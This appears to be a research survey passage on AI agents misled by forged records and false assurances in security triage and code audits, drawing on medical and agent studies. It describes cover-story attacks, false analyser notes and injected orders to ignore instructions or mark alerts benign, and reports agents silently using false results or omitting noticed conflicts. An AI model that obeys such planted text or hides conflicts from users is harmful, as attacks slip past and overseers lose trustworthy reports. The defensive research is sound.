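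Sometimes records conflict even though neither is forged. For example, a ticket system might keep a former manager as the default approver for months. Suppose 2% of genuine tickets and 20% of forged ones name an approver who has left, so the conflict has a likelihood ratio of 10. An agent that had estimated a 62% probability of an attack, allowing for forgery as in the earlier calculation, should now raise its estimate to 94%, which is a strong reason to escalate but not proof of an attack.

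### Reporting a conflict without being asked

Models flag far fewer conflicts when doing another task than when asked to look for them. Liu and colleagues first had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare claims with each source document separately. It identified 90.1% of the claims that had documents on both sides, and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the others. They also asked three other models to write short reports on 100 subjects, using documents that disagreed. Some 50–56% of the claims in these reports had sources both for and against them but did not reconcile the two in their wording. Telling the models to hedge and acknowledge conflicts changed each model's figure by less than two percentage points.

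The true gap is probably smaller than the measured one, because the model that did the checking did not write the reports. The scoring can also split a fair sentence, such as "one study found a benefit and another found none", into two claims and count both as ignoring a conflict.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) give a clearer measurement in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* because they recorded what each agent had read. They planted 73 conflicting figures in the documents for 11 legal reviews, then asked agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 for the usual report on warning signs. Agents working alone read both figures in 50.2% of cases but flagged the conflict in only 16.2%, or about a third of the cases in which they had read both.

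Dividing the documents among several agents increased the share of conflicts that they read in full to 68.7%, but they flagged only 13.2%. Each worker summarised its own documents for a lead agent and often left out a figure that looked unremarkable on its own. The final report flagged 34.2% of the conflicts when one worker had read both figures, but 10.0% when different workers had read them. A security team that gives tickets to one agent and badge records to another could miss the Reyes conflict in the same way.

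Agents may also notice a problem without telling the user. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, secretly altered the results of web searches and calculations. When agents used a false result in their answer, they warned the user only 4.2% of the time. In the calculations where two Qwen reasoning models gave the false result, they had mentioned a conflict in their reasoning 88–96% of the time. These conflicts were partly with the models' own knowledge, but models might also stay quiet about a conflict between two documents. Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, gave a very small Qwen model pairs of contradictory documents and asked it to describe any disagreement before answering. It did so 35.3% of the time. The internal activity that tracked its choice of document was strongest in a different layer from the activity that tracked disclosure,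 which suggests that choosing a document and disclosing the disagreement are partly separate processes.

A model may also describe the record it expected instead of the one it read. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), models that approved a faulty proof had restated the faulty step in its correct form, so their reports contained no error to flag. An agent could similarly summarise the ticket as "approved by the database manager", as tickets normally are, and leave out the name that would have exposed the problem.

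The output format also matters. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) covers agents that had to choose between a user's stored preference and a conflicting instruction. When they resolved the conflict by calling a tool, they produced no text in 98.8% of runs. An agent that closes alerts through a tool call would have nowhere to mention Reyes unless the tool had a field for conflicting records. If that field were required, the agent would also be answering a direct question about conflicts, which models handle better than reporting them unprompted.

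### Logs and consistent forgeries

Most of these benchmarks use encyclopedia text, news or policies, and none appears to test whether a model notices a forged record that contradicts a security log. One of the closest tests, *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (2026), compares what patients say with their health records. The system detected 84.4% of the planted discrepancies, but only 14% of those it detected were contradictions, and most were missing information. Another, *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (2026), uses forensic records but looks for errors that the model introduced while processing them.

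Logs could be easier to check than prose in one respect, because a model can match account names and badge numbers exactly. But they could also produce more harmless contradictions, because clocks on different machines disagree and some records arrive late. An agent that treated every mismatch as suspicious would escalate far too often. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of intrusion detection on individual machines, no detection system yet reasons formally about whether timestamps are consistent when an attacker may have altered them.

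A more basic limit is that a forger who controls every source the agent can see doesn't have to leave any contradiction. Neither does an intruder who controls only the tickets and chat but knows what the other records contain. An intruder who can read the staff directory and ask a current employee, for example, can name a current manager as the approver. The intruder can also leave out details the agent could check, by writing "approved by the on-call team" instead of naming someone.

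Finding no contradiction is therefore weak evidence that the ticket is genuine. On the same assumptions as before, 80% of forgers and 98% of honest ticket writers would name an approver who still works at the company. If the agent checks the approver and finds nothing wrong, the probability of an attack should fall only from 62% to 57%.

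## Studies of early commitment in multi-step work

An agent that has accepted a forged migration ticket as genuine has little reason to look up who approved it, so whether it catches the forgery may depend on what it concluded a few steps earlier. Tests that supply all the evidence at once can't measure this. Some studies instead follow a model through a whole task and record when it settles on an explanation and whether later evidence changes that explanation.

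### How an early guess shapes the search

An agent's guess affects its next query. An agent that suspects a migration searches the team's chat for "migration", while one that suspects theft looks for unusual logins to the administrator's account. The query limits what the agent can find, since a chat search returns the planted message but can't return a login from an unfamiliar country. The guess also affects how the agent reads the results. A large transfer to an unknown server is alarming by itself but looks routine to an agent that expects a migration. The agent's notes also stay in its context, so it rereads its earlier conclusion at every later step.

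The query an agent chooses because it fits an early guess may be the least informative. In the earlier example, a forger always plants a chat message and a real migration produces one 70% of the time, so finding the message should raise the probability of an attack only slightly, from 62% to 70%. Checking the server inventory would move it to either 8% or 94%. An agent that has settled on a migration would probably search the chat and treat the message as confirmation of the migration.

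### Error snowballing

In error snowballing, an early mistake leads a model to make further mistakes that fit it. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. The models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and then justified that answer. For example, GPT-4 wrongly denied that 9677 is prime and then claimed that 13 × 745 = 9677. When the researchers asked each model about its false claims in a separate conversation, ChatGPT recognised 67% as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain most of them.

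According to the researchers, the model commits to an answer before it has done the necessary reasoning, and then continues in a way that fits the word it has already written. A simple preference for "no" could also explain the results on prime numbers, because a model that always answered "no" would deny both that 9677 is prime and that 13 divides it. But it can't explain the other two sets, where the wrong answer was "yes". Asking the models to reason first removed most of the errors, but when GPT-4 still went wrong, its reasoning contained snowballed claims about 95% of the time.

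Those models are now very old. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ran a more controlled test on newer ones. On each turn, the model looked up a word's number in a supplied list and added it to a running total. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, its chance of completing *t* steps without an error is *p*^*t*. At 99% accuracy per step, that chance falls to half after 69 steps. In the experiment, accuracy per step itself fell as the task went on.

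To find out why, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. The researchers scored only whether the latest addition was right, so a wrong total carried over from an earlier turn did not count as an error. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering were unaffected by earlier mistakes.

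A reasoning model might still be vulnerable to a false explanation. In the addition task, the list always contained the right number for the next step, even after a mistake, but a wrong explanation of an alert changes which records the agent looks up. Mistakes are also harder to recover from in conversation than in addition. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Laban and colleagues in which models that went wrong in a conversation did not recover.

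### Where long tasks go wrong

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs of coding agents built on seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Failed runs had a median length of 27 steps. Half had made the decisive error by step 7 and were beyond recovery by about step 12, but half showed no sign of trouble until about step 16. In one run, a command to enter the project folder silently failed at step 2. The agent took the lack of output for success, built a whole website in the wrong folder, and saw its first error message at step 23.

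The most common cause of decisive errors was acting on an unverified assumption, which accounted for 31% of them. Runs could still succeed after a mistake, and 71% of the successful ones recovered from at least one. Agents responded to a warning sign in 92% of successful runs, but did so before the point of no return in only 37% of failed ones. Part of the gap exists because the first warning sign came too late in many failed runs.

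The annotators inferred the point of no return from the agent's failure to recover. *PIVOT* (2026) tested for it directly on travel planning. The researchers kept the first *k* steps of a failed run and had a model continue from there. The last *k* from which it could still succeed marks the point of no return. This point came partway through the run in 14 of 20 cases, at the first step in 4, and at the last step in 2. The wrong value did not appear until the final plan, although the agent had retrieved the right one earlier.

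Agents often fail even when they already have the necessary evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through a run. In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs, the contradicting evidence was in an agent's input, but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. When agents did change their plans, they typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. A language model made these judgments, and the paper reports no measure of its agreement with human annotators. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents use such evidence successfully.

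In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, by Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), human experts reviewed 2,790 research runs, including successful ones. They found errors in about two thirds of all runs and in 36.9% of those that succeeded. A typical harmful error began as a claim without enough support, which later steps reused as an established fact. Gaps in the evidence were the most common fault, but missed checks and anchoring were more closely associated with failure. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), agents choosing among many tools left a workable path and failed to return to it, often even after retrieving tools that would have helped.

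Some newer models recover more often. *GTAGym* (2026) tested six models on video-game tasks and recorded what happened after the first error. Two GPT models, Astra and Sol, resumed progress within ten decisions in 65.7% and 49.3% of cases, compared with 21.6–25.6% for the other four. But most of these errors were in steering and timing, and their effects, such as driving off the road, are visible on the screen, while an agent that wrongly believes in a migration gets no such signal.

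### Confidence without enough evidence

A model's confidence should rise when it learns something useful, not merely because the conversation is longer. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, tested this with games in which a model guesses a hidden city or object from a series of hints. For comparison, they replaced a hint with an exchange that gave no information, such as asking whether this was a valid hint and answering "yes".

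The results depended heavily on how the researchers asked about confidence. Llama-3.1-8B, an old and small model, named the right city only 14.5% of the time, and its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 74.9 percentage points. When the researchers instead asked whether the hints were enough to show that its answer was the only correct one, and measured the probability it gave to "yes", the gap fell to 35.2 points. This measure also rose much more steadily as hints arrived and, across the four models tested, better separated real hints from empty exchanges. A triage agent could similarly report whether its records rule out theft, as well as how sure it is of a migration.

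Genuine evidence can also make a model too confident. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a finding by Lathkar that, when a question requires several facts, confirming one of them can make confident wrong answers more common until the model has the rest. In the database case, confirming that the administrator is a real employee might have this effect. In the paper's own experiments on errors that persisted when the question was repeated, new evidence corrected the errors only when it contained the answer itself, and log records seldom contain a statement that an export was theft.

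### Premature closure in medical tests

Premature closure is a familiar cause of diagnostic error among doctors. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, measured it in five models. They removed the correct option from 250 questions in MedQA, which is based on US medical licensing exams, and 245 in AfriMed-QA, an African counterpart. They mixed these with a similar number of intact questions and told the models to abstain if no option was appropriate. The models still answered 55–81% of the altered MedQA questions and 53–82% of the altered AfriMed-QA ones.

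The researchers also used 861 health conversations from a test set called HealthBench, and 191 requests that doctors had written to provoke unsafe answers. On average, the models committed too soon in 30% of the conversations and 78% of the adversarial requests. The table gives the rate for each model in per cent, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a safety prompt:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Grok 3 |
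|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 81 → 65 | 78 → 53 | 55 → 48 | 64 → 42 | 75 → 29 |
| AfriMed-QA | 82 → 66 | 74 → 48 | 53 → 45 | 68 → 47 | 73 → 34 |
| HealthBench | 25 → 19 | 45 → 38 | 34 → 28 | 21 → 16 | 24 → 16 |
| Adversarial requests | 59 → 51 | 91 → 82 | 77 → 62 | 74 → 54 | 90 → 76 |

For the exam questions, the safety prompt told models to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct. For the open-ended questions, it told them to admit when they lacked information and to recommend immediate care if the case might be urgent. The prompt improved every model's results on every test, but all five still committed too soon on most of the adversarial requests. Grok 3 improved greatly on the exams but lost accuracy on the intact questions, where the other four models lost only about one percentage point.

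Removing the right option creates a situation similar to that of an agent that lists a migration, an audit and a faulty backup as possible explanations of the export, leaves out theft, and picks the best of the three. It doesn't quite test whether a model stops searching too soon, because the model has nothing further to look up. Some of the adversarial requests also test obedience. One described a child with clear signs of appendicitis and told the model to write notes for sending the child home. GPT-5.4 was the main judge on the open-ended tests and also one of the models tested.

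*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* measures how much information 32 models requested while diagnosing 20 invented blood-cancer cases. The models worked in three rounds, requesting one piece of information at a time. They asked for about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last. Several requested just one or two items in that round before answering, so they missed genetic results that guide treatment. Models that requested more information were more accurate (a correlation of 0.69), although more capable models may be better at both.

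The quality of the written reasoning was little help in spotting wrong diagnoses. It was rated high in 91% of the evaluations, while overall accuracy averaged 56%. Models varied widely in how often they recovered from a first diagnosis that was not fully correct. By the last round, Claude Opus 4.5 had corrected all six of these diagnoses, while Qwen3 Next 80B had corrected one of 14. The average rate of failure to recover is partly due to the last round requiring a more specific diagnosis, which is also why about half of the diagnoses that were right in the first round no longer earned full credit in the last.

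### Answering too early and answering wrongly

A wrong verdict is premature only if the agent could still have found evidence that should have changed it. In the database case, three different failures would all close the alert:

| What the agent did | Fault | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Read the ticket and never checked the server inventory | Premature closure | More searching |
| Saw that the inventory did not list the server, but accepted the migration anyway | Poor use of evidence | Better weighing of the evidence |
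| Checked every available record and found them all consistent with the forgery | Neither | A record the intruder could not alter |

One way to separate these is to give the model the complete file and see whether it then answers correctly. Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025) did this with six models in *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using cases modelled on medical students' oral exams. Gemini 2.5 Pro's leading diagnosis was right in 35% of cases when it had to ask for each finding, and in 69% when it had the full file. At least half of the cases it got wrong when it had to ask were therefore ones it could solve with the full file. The other five models' accuracy roughly doubled or more than doubled.

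That gap reflects poor choices of question as well as stopping too soon. A language model sorted the failures by cause and counted 291 cases of premature closure, 348 of poor initial hypotheses, 90 of inadequate tests and 9 of coding errors. The paper doesn't give the total number of cases sorted, so these counts don't give a rate of premature closure. The six models also tended to grow more confident in any diagnosis they kept, whether or not it was right.

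The medical studies mostly found too little searching, whereas Wang, Wen and colleagues mostly found that agents didn't use evidence they already had. The same model can have both problems, as GPT-5.4 did in *DRNOISE*. Requiring an agent to run more queries would address only the first problem.

### Measuring commitment inside a model

A defender would ideally detect that an agent has settled on an answer before it gives a verdict. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for a sign of this in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. They had Llama-3.1-70B answer each of 100 questions ten times, with some randomness, using a search tool. At the end of step 4 they recorded the hidden state **h** in each run and averaged the similarity over all pairs of runs:

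similarity = average of cos(**h**ᵢ, **h**ⱼ) over all pairs of runs *i* and *j*

A similarity of 1 means that the hidden states all point in the same direction. Questions with higher similarity at step 4 had less variation in the total number of steps (correlation −0.35). The researchers interpret high similarity as a sign that the agent has settled into a stable course.

The researchers caution that this does not make the course wrong or premature. Similarity averaged 0.903 on questions the model usually got right and 0.932 on questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that was not statistically significant. The correlation also disappeared on the harder questions. Much of it seems to come from the runs having retrieved the same text, because it disappeared once the researchers accounted for how similar that text was. The method also does not show an individual run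 rejecting evidence that should have changed its course.

Mehta and Datta also tried a prompt telling the agent to commit to a strategy. Runs with this prompt were more alike than runs with filler text of the same length, but the prompt did not improve accuracy. A planted ticket could have a similar effect. Ten runs on the database export would probably all find the ticket, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the migration was real.

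### From medicine to security

Doctors and security analysts both start with a vague complaint and do differential diagnosis, which means listing the possible explanations and looking for findings that distinguish them. Both also have to decide when they have checked enough. An agent that stops after one plausible diagnosis may well stop after one ticket that offers a plausible explanation, so the medical studies are a reasonable source of hypotheses about security triage. Their error rates don't apply there, because the models, tasks and penalties for a wrong answer all differ.

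The largest difference between medical diagnosis and a security investigation is that patients rarely fabricate evidence. They may omit or exaggerate symptoms, but they usually can't fake a laboratory result. An intruder can write some of the evidence an agent reads, and *StateFence* (Dai and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026) describes how one corrupted judgment can carry over into later steps of an investigation. More searching is therefore a less dependable remedy in security, because another search of the chat may return another planted message, while another laboratory test usually brings a doctor closer to the truth.

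Stopping early is sometimes justified in medicine because tests can be slow, expensive or painful, but a log query takes little time or money. A patient with the wrong diagnosis may also come back when the treatment fails, whereas a closed alert may never be reviewed again.

Handler and colleagues found that when a question lacked important details, models committed too soon in 5–36% of cases if it contained signs of urgency, and in 73–96% if nothing seemed urgent. This is particularly worrying for security because, if triage agents behave the same way, they would be least likely to ask for more information when a cover story makes the export look routine. None of these studies tested that on a security alert.

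## Experiments with false assurances in code audits

A triage agent that accepts a cover story may not have found the record that contradicts it. Code audits avoid this problem because a model auditing a short function for security flaws has the whole function in its context. If someone tells it that line 12 contains a safety check, it can read that line to check.

Such claims often come from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Developers increasingly pass an analyser's findings to a language model. The analyser can give a false assurance by reporting a check that does not exist, or raise a false alarm by reporting that an existing check is missing. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested whether models scrutinise the two equally.

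### True and false notes about the same operation

Liu and Gao took 916 pairs of C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, a collection of real security fixes. A good auditor flags the vulnerable version in each pair and clears the repaired one. The researchers' own analyser listed the risky operations in each function, such as memory accesses and divisions. For each operation, its notes gave the conditions that always hold there and anything the function fails to guarantee.

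In one pair, the program uses a number to decide which part of memory to access. The vulnerable version does not check whether the number is negative, but the repaired version does. A true note on the vulnerable version warns that this check is missing. The fabricated note claims the check is on line 12, but that line only returns an error code.

The same function went to the models under up to six conditions:

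| Notes supplied | Version of the function |
|---|---|
| None | Both |
| All true notes | Both |
| True notes on operations the repair affected | Both |
| True notes on other operations | Both |
| False assurance that the missing check exists | Vulnerable |
| False alarm that the added check is missing | Repaired |

Eleven model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI produced 16,572 audits, mostly with extended reasoning turned off. The main comparisons used 187 of the pairs, and the others were used to develop and test remedies.

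Any note can change a verdict by drawing the model's attention to the right operation. Liu and Gao therefore compared each false note with a true note about the same operation.

### What the false notes changed

True notes hardly helped. Supplying all of them raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points in the two configurations that received them. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for the first four configurations, with true notes and then with false ones:

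| Configuration | Vulnerable functions, false assurance | Repaired functions, false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75 → 64 | 67 → 79 |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87 → 90 | 37 → 55 |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97 → 83 | 29 → 32 |
| qwen-plus | 88 → 87 | 31 → 39 |

With false assurances, deepseek-chat missed ten vulnerable functions that it had found with true notes, and found one that it had missed with them. Among seven models added later, glm-5.2 and kimi-k3 each lost 19 points, qwen3.7-flash lost 14 and qwen3.7-max lost 13. False alarms significantly raised accuracy in two of the eleven configurations and did not significantly lower it in any.

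The 19-point loss is the largest in a wide range. On a fresh set of functions, deepseek-chat lost only 6 points, which was not significant, while qwen-plus, which had seemed unaffected, lost 11. When all the functions tested are pooled, each model lost 8 points.

The comparison with true notes also does not fully isolate the effect of a false assurance, because on a vulnerable function the false assurance replaces a true warning. A model might then miss the flaw because it believed the assurance or because it never saw the warning. When Liu and Gao deleted every assurance from the notes, including the false ones, deepseek-chat's detection did not recover, which suggests that the missing warning matters. However, the deletion also removed useful true assurances, which may have cancelled out a gain. An intruder who plants a ticket usually leaves the original alert in place, so a false assurance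 alone could have a smaller effect than Liu and Gao measured.

### Measuring the asymmetry

Accuracy is a poor measure of trust in the notes, because some models flag almost everything. With true notes, qwen-plus judged 77% of functions vulnerable, which left little room for a false alarm to push it further. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

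assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

The asymmetry is zero if a model follows both kinds of false note equally, and positive if it follows assurances more. The researchers devised this measure after seeing results from the first four configurations, so they recorded a hypothesis and an analysis plan before running seven new models. Across those seven, the mean asymmetry was +0.16 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.24), and six had a positive asymmetry.

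This figure combines two effects. False assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by 0.11 on average, while false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by 0.06. About a third of the asymmetry therefore comes from models rejecting false alarms, which doesn't help an intruder who wants a real alert closed.

A simpler explanation is that outside information just makes a model more or less willing to flag code. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern when eight models were told that an automated analysis had marked a function "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 28 percentage points more of the vulnerable functions when they were labeled "VULNERABLE" than when they were labeled "SAFE", but also 32 points more of the harmless ones. With the same change of label, GPT-5.2 flagged 9 points fewer of the vulnerable functions and 11 points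 fewer of the harmless ones. The label changed how often both models flagged code, but it didn't make either model better at telling the vulnerable and harmless versions apart.

A change in willingness alone can't explain Liu and Gao's result, because it would make models follow false alarms as readily as false assurances. The difference may come from how specific the claims were. A note about a missing check identifies the operation to examine, but a bare label doesn't. Models may follow vague alarms and check specific ones, although neither study compared the two directly.

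### Why models check alarms and accept assurances

Liu and Gao suggest that an alarm about a missing check leads the model to examine the operation, where it finds the check and rejects the alarm. In their account, an assurance that the check exists doesn't lead the model to examine the operation, so it often repeats the assurance as fact and moves on to other operations.

The models' written answers fit this account. deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in at least 80% of its answers and false assurances in at least 28%. For kimi-k3 the figures were 61% and 24%. qwen-plus was the exception. It disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms, and false assurances did not mislead it on those functions.

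Assurances might also be harder to refute. One check is enough to disprove an alarm, but disproving an assurance can mean showing that no such check exists anywhere. To test this, the researchers asked deepseek-chat only to compare each claim with the code. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually detect both when asked. Difficulty still seems to play some part, since among 57 pairs, the model refuted every false claim for 48 of the repaired functions but only 36 of the vulnerable ones.

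In the same test, the model rejected 45% of the true warnings but only 2% of the true assurances, so some of its success against false alarms may come from a general tendency to reject warnings. That tendency would be dangerous in triage, because an agent with the same habits would question the alert (a warning) and accept the migration ticket (an assurance).

The models trusted the notes but often disputed the alarms, even though the prompt described the analysis behind both as exact for the function's own code. That description therefore does little to justify their trust in the notes. Liu and Gao compare this trust to automation bias, in which people let an automated aid replace their own checks, but they acknowledge that they have not demonstrated the mechanism. Models trained to be agreeable might instead accept more readily any statement that reduces their work.

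### Instructions that failed and checks that helped

Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes. The most promising instruction presented each assurance as a claim to verify. On the original functions, it raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 64% to 82%. On 66 new functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which was not significant. Liu and Gao had picked this instruction as the best of four methods based on results from the original functions, which probably exaggerated the gain there.

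If the model had no separate task of checking the notes against the code, printing the relevant line beside each note did not help either, even when the line visibly contradicted the note.

The remedy that worked best divided the audit into two calls to the model:

1. The first call receives the function and the notes. It marks each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear, and quotes the code that decides it.
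2. The second call audits the function. It receives the confirmed claims, the unclear ones with a mark, and a separate list of claims that the code contradicts.

The evidence that this method helps is good for deepseek-chat but weak for qwen-plus. The researchers chose it using one set of pairs, then tested it once on 300 others. deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. qwen-plus's detection rose from 78% to 84% under false assurances and fell by 5 points with true notes, but neither change was significant.

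In the development tests, listing the refuted claims as contradicted raised detection by 13 points, while silently removing them raised it by 6. An explicit contradiction directs the second auditor's attention to the operation, which an auditor who never sees the false claim may overlook.

### Taking the decision away from the model

A model can also dismiss a real flaw when nobody has planted misleading evidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems that filter out false alarms on 200 warnings about Android drivers, including 40 confirmed bugs. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5 with access to the source code, dismissed 18 of the 40 bugs. When instructed to avoid missing bugs, it dismissed 11.

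Li and colleagues explain that a harmless verdict needs stronger evidence because one way of triggering an error proves that a bug exists, while ruling the bug out means excluding every way. In one of their examples, the code checks a number just before using it, but this seemingly safe check lets certain negative values through. The program then converts the number to a smaller format, which turns those values into ones large enough to cause the error.

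Their alternative has the model write a small program that reproduces the surroundings of the suspect code. A conventional analyser then checks that program for all possible inputs, and the system dismisses a warning only if the analyser rules out the error. The system also checks for signs that the model's program has left out relevant inputs or steps. With GPT-5.5, the method removed 102 of the 160 false alarms and none of the confirmed bugs. Codex with the cautious instruction had removed 123 false alarms, so the safer method left more for people to review. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the analyser's results but let it make the final decision, it dismissed four real bugs.

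This method depends on an analyser that can rule out an error by calculation. No comparable tool can prove that a company planned a migration, so a triage system could divide the work in the same way but could not offer the same guarantee.

### Why Thornton found no effect

Thornton's test of false comments, which had no significant effect on any of eight models, seems to contradict these results. The two studies differed in several ways:

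| | Thornton | Liu and Gao |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek Chat, Sonar Pro and three open models | Eleven configurations from four Chinese companies |
| Vulnerable code | 100 invented samples, typically 15–60 lines | 83 real functions in the main comparison, up to 150 lines |
| Languages | Python, JavaScript and Java | C and C++ |
| False claim | Comment in the code | Analyser's note beside the code |
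| Adapted to the model under test | No | No |
| Change in detection | From 4 points lower to 5 points higher | Up to 19 points lower |

The choice of models explains only part of the difference. Both studies used DeepSeek's deepseek-chat, although the company may have changed the model behind that name between the studies. In Thornton's test, deepseek-chat's detection rate rose from 89% to 93% with the false comments present.

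The flaws in Thornton's study were probably easier to recognise. Ordinary static analysers could detect all of them, and the five commercial models found 89–96% when the code had no comments. Shahriar and colleagues found that a "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE" label shifted detection by about 20 points for flaws that require following a program's state, compared with 13 for flaws with a recognisable pattern. A false comment may have little effect when the flaw is obvious. The source of the assurance could matter too, since a model may give more weight to an analyser than to the person who wrote the code.

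Thornton's sample was also too small to rule out a moderate effect on the weaker models, which changed their verdicts on 22–29 of the 100 samples, in both directions. If 24 verdicts had changed, with a net loss of eight detections caused by the comments, the standard test would have given a p-value of about 0.15. The experiment could therefore have missed a loss of 8 points, the pooled figure for two of Liu and Gao's models. The commercial models changed far fewer verdicts, so there is stronger evidence that they resisted these particular comments.

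Thornton also found that supplying an analyser's true findings raised detection to 96.9%, whereas Liu and Gao found little benefit from true notes. Thornton's samples were all vulnerable, so a hint that only made models flag more code would have looked like an improvement. Liu and Gao also tested repaired functions, where such a hint would have led to false alarms.

Fixed comments are a weak test of a detector because a determined attacker can adapt them. In *ALIBI*, fabricated claims adapted to the detector defeated all four detectors tested. Isolating the code from the claims helped more than warning the models about them.

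### Checking the claims in a ticket

A triage system could use the two-call method to check a ticket's claims before judging the alert. For the database export, the first call would compare the ticket with the server inventory, the staff records and the script's actions, so it would have to look up Reyes instead of accepting the name.

Many claims in a ticket would be harder to settle than claims about code. Even with the whole function available, deepseek-chat marked 14% of the false assurances as unclear. An agent that can see only tickets and chat would have to mark most claims in a careful forgery as unclear, and Liu and Gao's method passes unclear claims on to the auditor. The checking call would also have to mark a claim as unclear when its only support is a record that someone using the same stolen account could have written, such as the chat message.

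## Simulated security investigations

Canale's experiment is the closest published one to the database export. It plants cover stories in a simulated company's records and counts how many attacks a triage model then dismisses. The model could not look up a ticket or ask the team that supposedly approved the work, whereas the code auditors could see the whole function.

### The company and its alerts

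Canale modelled the company on public descriptions of Google's infrastructure. The company has 200 employees with 343 computers, 23 services running on 166 machines, and 35 kinds of log that together record about 415,000 events a day. The simulator adds 26 types of attack and labels every event that is part of an attack. In one type, an account connects from Zurich and, 40 minutes later, from São Paulo. The simulator also adds legitimate work that resembles an attack, such as emergency access during an outage or a nightly backup that copies a lot of data.

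Software converts these events into alerts before any model is involved. Each detection rule that fires raises a risk score for the person, device or service concerned. If the current risk is *r* and the new signal has weight *w*, the new risk is

1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*)

so signals with weights of 0.5 and 0.6 give a risk of 0.8. Rules that fire often carry less weight, and the risk halves every six hours.

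The main triage test covers two simulated days. After a warm-up period there were 73 attacks, and the software detected 39 of them. It raised 114 alerts, 65 of which concerned an attack. The model received the events behind each alert, along with details such as a person's role, usual working hours and on-call status.

An attack can set off several alerts, so closing one may not hide the attack. Canale therefore counts an attack as lost only when no alert about it is left. That is a stricter test of harm than scoring each alert separately.

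### Attacks lost without a cover story

The models dismissed many attacks before anyone tried to persuade them:

| Who triaged the alerts | Detected attacks lost, out of 39 | False alarms left per day |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 32.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small and cheap model | 17 (44%) | 2.7 |
| Gemini 4 | 12 (31%) | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4 with search tools | 9 (23%) | 9.3 |

Working from the supplied records alone, both models removed about 90% of the false alarms, the job a company would buy them to do, but they also missed a third or more of the attacks. This baseline is imperfect because a tenth of the fields that attackers could write to contained instruction-like strings, but a separate test showed that those strings hardly ever changed a verdict.

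Neither model cited an event that was absent from its input, so invented evidence doesn't explain the losses. The cause is clearer in a small open model that Canale trained for the job, which found the right records but sometimes accepted an innocent explanation for them. Of the events it cited on attack alerts, 99% belonged to the attack, yet it still closed between 16% and 27% of those alerts, depending on its training.

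The prompt may have encouraged this by telling the models, with examples, that legitimate activity often looks suspicious. That is true of most companies, but more than half the alerts in this test were about real attacks, so a model that relied on this guidance would close too many alerts. Canale used only one family of prompts, so the 31–44% range applies to these models under these instructions and could change considerably under others.

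When Flash-lite could query more records with search tools, it missed fewer attacks but let through 18.7 false alarms a day instead of 2.7. The extra records may have improved its judgment, or they may only have made it less likely to close any alert.

### Orders that failed and stories that worked

Canale first planted fixed strings that address the model directly, such as an order to ignore its instructions or to classify the alert as benign. When every field the attacker could write contained such strings, they caused flash-lite to dismiss one attack and stopped it from dismissing three others. Gemini 4 dismissed none and tended to call these cases malicious. It apparently treated an embedded order as another sign of an attack.

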